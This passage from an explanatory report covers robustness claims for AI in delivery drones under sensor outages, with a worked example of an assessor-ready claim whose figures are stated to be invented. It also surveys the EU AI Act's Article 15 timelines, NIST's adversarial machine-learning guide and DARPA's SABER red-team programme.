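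| The certified cases resemble real ones | Repeat the calculation on recent flights, including some in bad weather |
| Missing inputs behave as the proof assumes | Disable the real sensor and record what the software receives |

The last assumption would be easy to overlook with model B, because its proof treats a deleted input as zero. If a sensor got stuck on a value contributing −3.0, the model would classify a clear obstacle as an empty landing spot, even though the proof would still be correct.

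### A claim an assessor could accept

The table compares a specific claim about the delivery drone with a vague one that an assessor should reject. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Claim to accept | Claim to reject |
|---|---|---|
| System | Drone model 4, software version 4.2 | "Our drones" |
| Channel | Satellite positioning, with all other channels working | "GPS" |
| Budget | Up to 60 seconds without a fix per flight, in any number of outages | "GPS-denied environments" |
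| Adversary | Knows the software and the planned route, but not the drone's live position estimate | Not stated |
| Pattern | Outages at random times, and the worst of 20,000 patterns tried by a search: two 30-second outages, the second at the start of descent | "Challenging conditions" |
| Result with random outages | No collisions in 300 independent flights, so a 95% upper bound of about 1% for similar conditions | "99% reliable" |
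| Result with the worst pattern | No collisions in 50 real flights, so an upper bound of about 6%; largest position error 3.4 metres, with 5 metres of free space | Not stated |
| Confidence | True error inside the drone's stated 95% range in 94% of readings | Not stated |
| Fallback | Lands at a site checked in advance once its estimated error passes 4 metres; two false fallbacks in 1,000 normal flights | "Advanced failsafe technology" |
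| Recovery | Normal flight within 14 seconds of the signal's return, in the slowest case | Not stated |
| Not covered | Counterfeit signals, simultaneous radio jamming, snow-covered ground | Not stated |

The 6% figure matters more than the 1% when someone can produce the worst pattern on purpose. An assessor who finds 6% too high can ask for 300 flights with that pattern. If none of them ends in a collision, the bound falls to about 1%.

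The assessor should also be able to rerun the worst pattern and try a few the maker hasn't seen. The claim lapses when the software or sensors change. For a model that retrains every week, the operator can store the worst patterns from earlier searches, replay them on each new version, and run a fresh search before any major release.

### Rules and test programmes

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Makers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act doesn't require a backup plan. Systems that keep learning in use also need safeguards against biased outputs feeding back into later inputs.

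Article 15 also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which it describes as attempts to manipulate the training data. The article doesn't mention withheld data, though selectively deleting records probably fits that description, and a jammed sensor could count as a fault in the system's surroundings. Makers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum score and doesn't expressly require them to say how accuracy changes when data is missing.

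The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as education, employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. A type of system on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the duties until its maker significantly changes the design.

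Under the amended AI Act, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to drones or cars, because they fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I. That section lists motor vehicles in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* and unmanned aircraft in a copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Machinery has now moved there too. However, a summary from the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), gives machinery and aviation equipment as examples for the 2028 date. For aviation, the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes more detailed rules, so the drone's maker should watch for changes to aviation law.

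NIST's guide is voluntary, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The guide classifies attacks partly by the adversary's goals, abilities and knowledge. It defines an availability attack as deliberate interference that stops people from getting timely and reliable service, which could include jamming a drone's sensors. But it describes control of training data as the ability to insert or modify records and doesn't mention deletion. An engineer who used only its list of abilities could therefore leave the theft of flight logs out of the channel table.

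According to the *SABER* page of DARPA, the US military's research agency, the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown because the military has limited ability to test deployed systems. DARPA says that most earlier demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. Its SABER programme tries to attack AI under more realistic conditions. The programme aims to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and to test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

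SABER's page lists data poisoning, physical patches and model theft, but not jamming or withheld data. The programme may still cover some forms of denial, because DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) allows attacks on the infrastructure an AI system uses to perceive or decide, such as tampering with the environment in which a model runs. Switching off a drone's inertial chip would plausibly qualify. SABER is a research programme, so it doesn't oblige manufacturers to pass its tests.
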